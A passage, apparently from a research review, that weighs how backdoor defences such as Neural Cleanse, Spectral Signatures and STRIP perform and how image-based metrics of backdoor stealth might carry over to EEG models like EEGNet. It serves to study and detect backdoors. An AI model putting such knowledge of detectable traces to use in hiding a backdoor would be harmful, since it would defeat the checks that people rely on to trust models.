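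The team also ran ten defences, including Neural Cleanse, Spectral Signatures and STRIP. A defence tended to do better when the attack left large traces of the kind it examines. None of the defences could replace the full set of measurements.

The distinction between the three spaces applies directly to time series, but only some of the metrics do. Pixel-level measures such as mean squared error work on any signal, but EEG would need to replace the metrics that imitate human vision with ones that compare spectra and the relations between electrodes. Like TSBA's RMS figures, the input metrics are also limited because they compare each altered image with its own original.

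The feature-space metrics require only a model's internal representations, so researchers could apply them to EEGNet with little change. Two of the parameter metrics depend on the channels of convolutional networks, so they would suit EEGNet, DeepCNN and TCN but not an LSTM. For the same reason, Tajalli and colleagues did not use them on the image transformer they tested. The rank correlations may not carry over to EEG. Researchers would need to take the same measurements on several EEG attacks with similar success rates to learn whether a smaller trigger leaves a larger trace in the model.
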